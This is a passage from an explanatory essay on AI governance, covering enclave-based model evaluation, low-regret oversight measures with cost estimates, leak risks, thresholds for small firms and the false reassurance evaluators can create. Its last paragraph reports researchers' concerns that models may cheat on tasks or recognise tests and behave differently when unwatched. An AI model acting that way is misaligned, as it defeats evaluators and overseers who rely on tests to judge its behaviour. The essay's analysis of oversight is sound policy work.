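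Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways to check which data a developer had used to train a model. Their methods caught a range of attempts to cheat, but the tests were on small language models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which neither the developer nor the evaluator has to reveal its secrets. The test runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The two sides agree beforehand on open-source code, and the enclave runs only that code. One such evaluation, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used a private set of prompts designed to draw out harmful content.

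The enclave test shows that two parties can examine a model without trusting each other with it. It doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model, or whether a larger one exists elsewhere. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the full system on a frontier training run, let alone between two governments that expect each other to cheat. Monitoring chips would reveal little about a runaway that came from better methods instead of more computing power. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification now, because governments cannot sign an agreement that depends on it until it works.

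### Which measures are worth having anyway

Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that people would not regret if the danger never came. They ask that a measure should:

- target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
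- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely or harmless
- avoid putting cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse

Embedded evaluators cost little compared with the expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a team of six costs $3 million a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the danger at about 1 in 64,000 a year. If a catastrophe would cost $3.4 quadrillion, the expected loss is $53 billion a year. On these figures, the team would pay for itself by preventing one such catastrophe in 18,000. The planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture averages at least $400 million a year and would have to prevent one in 130. A team that found the open internet connections in Anthropic's tests would have been useful even if no catastrophe was possible.

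The table applies the criteria to several measures. The judgements are rough, and the cost of a halt comes from the earlier worked example.

| Measure | Cost if the danger never comes | Benefit if the danger never comes | Criterion it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for employees who report dangers | very low | exposes fraud and ordinary negligence | none obvious |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | low | lets other companies close the same security holes | none obvious |
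| Embedded evaluators | low for each team, plus the risk of leaks | they find faulty tests and weak security | cautious developers, if voluntary |
| Research on verifying chips | moderate | better protection for private data and models | none obvious |
| A fixed wait before internal use | weeks of delay for each model | time to find ordinary faults | cautious developers, if voluntary |
| A licence for every release | delay for every customer | catches some faulty products | spread of AI, misuse |
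| A halt to frontier development | about $1 trillion a year | little | cost, spread of AI |

A voluntary measure usually places little burden on society, but most of it falls on the companies that take the measure seriously. A rival that skips Anthropic's 14 days gains two weeks of research. Making the same measure compulsory removes that disadvantage, but it requires an agency with power over developers, which is the danger described in the last criterion. Fist and colleagues propose a compromise in which voluntary norms govern the disclosure of scientific information, and the law covers only risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that specify how a model should behave. This requires little of a regulator, but gives it no way to stop a developer that truthfully reports a danger and carries on.

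One of their seven areas, extending the American lead over China, is harder to call low-regret. They want a larger lead to buy time for managing risks and to improve the American position in negotiations. It could do that, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that they must hurry, and nobody could undo that effect if the danger turned out to be small.

### Leaks, small firms and false reassurance

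Developers worry most about secrets. Reuters reports that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. A leaked training method would help rivals, and criminals could use a leaked model. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access, but six more people on company laptops add little to a workforce of thousands. The developers' own defences are a larger concern. In December 2026, EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Fist and colleagues would keep major new breakthroughs out of public reports, but they consider the risk from publishing general technical measurements manageable because most frontier developers probably know them already.

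The burden on small firms depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes up 0.01% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, and half if it is $10 million. California avoids most of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But a small company that develops a dangerous ability cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger rival's methods, would escape most of the rules.

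False reassurance is harder to avoid, because people relax when they hear that an expert has checked something. Suppose officials working alone would catch a dangerous model 10% of the time, but a clean report from an evaluator leads them to halve their efforts, so that they catch only 5% of the models the evaluator missed. If the evaluator catches 10% of dangerous models, together they catch 14.5%. If it catches 3%, together they catch about 7.9%, which is worse than having no evaluator. With these invented figures, an evaluator helps only if it catches more than about 5.3% of dangerous models.

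Nobody knows what share real evaluators catch. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks for the sake of some long-term goal, which he called really good news. He also said that researchers can often conclude little from results beyond the setting of the test. OpenAI's Dan Selsam fears that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that researchers will no longer be able to evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Evaluators can partly make up for these limits by stating what they did not examine. Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to do so, which may be more useful to the public than some of the access they were refused.
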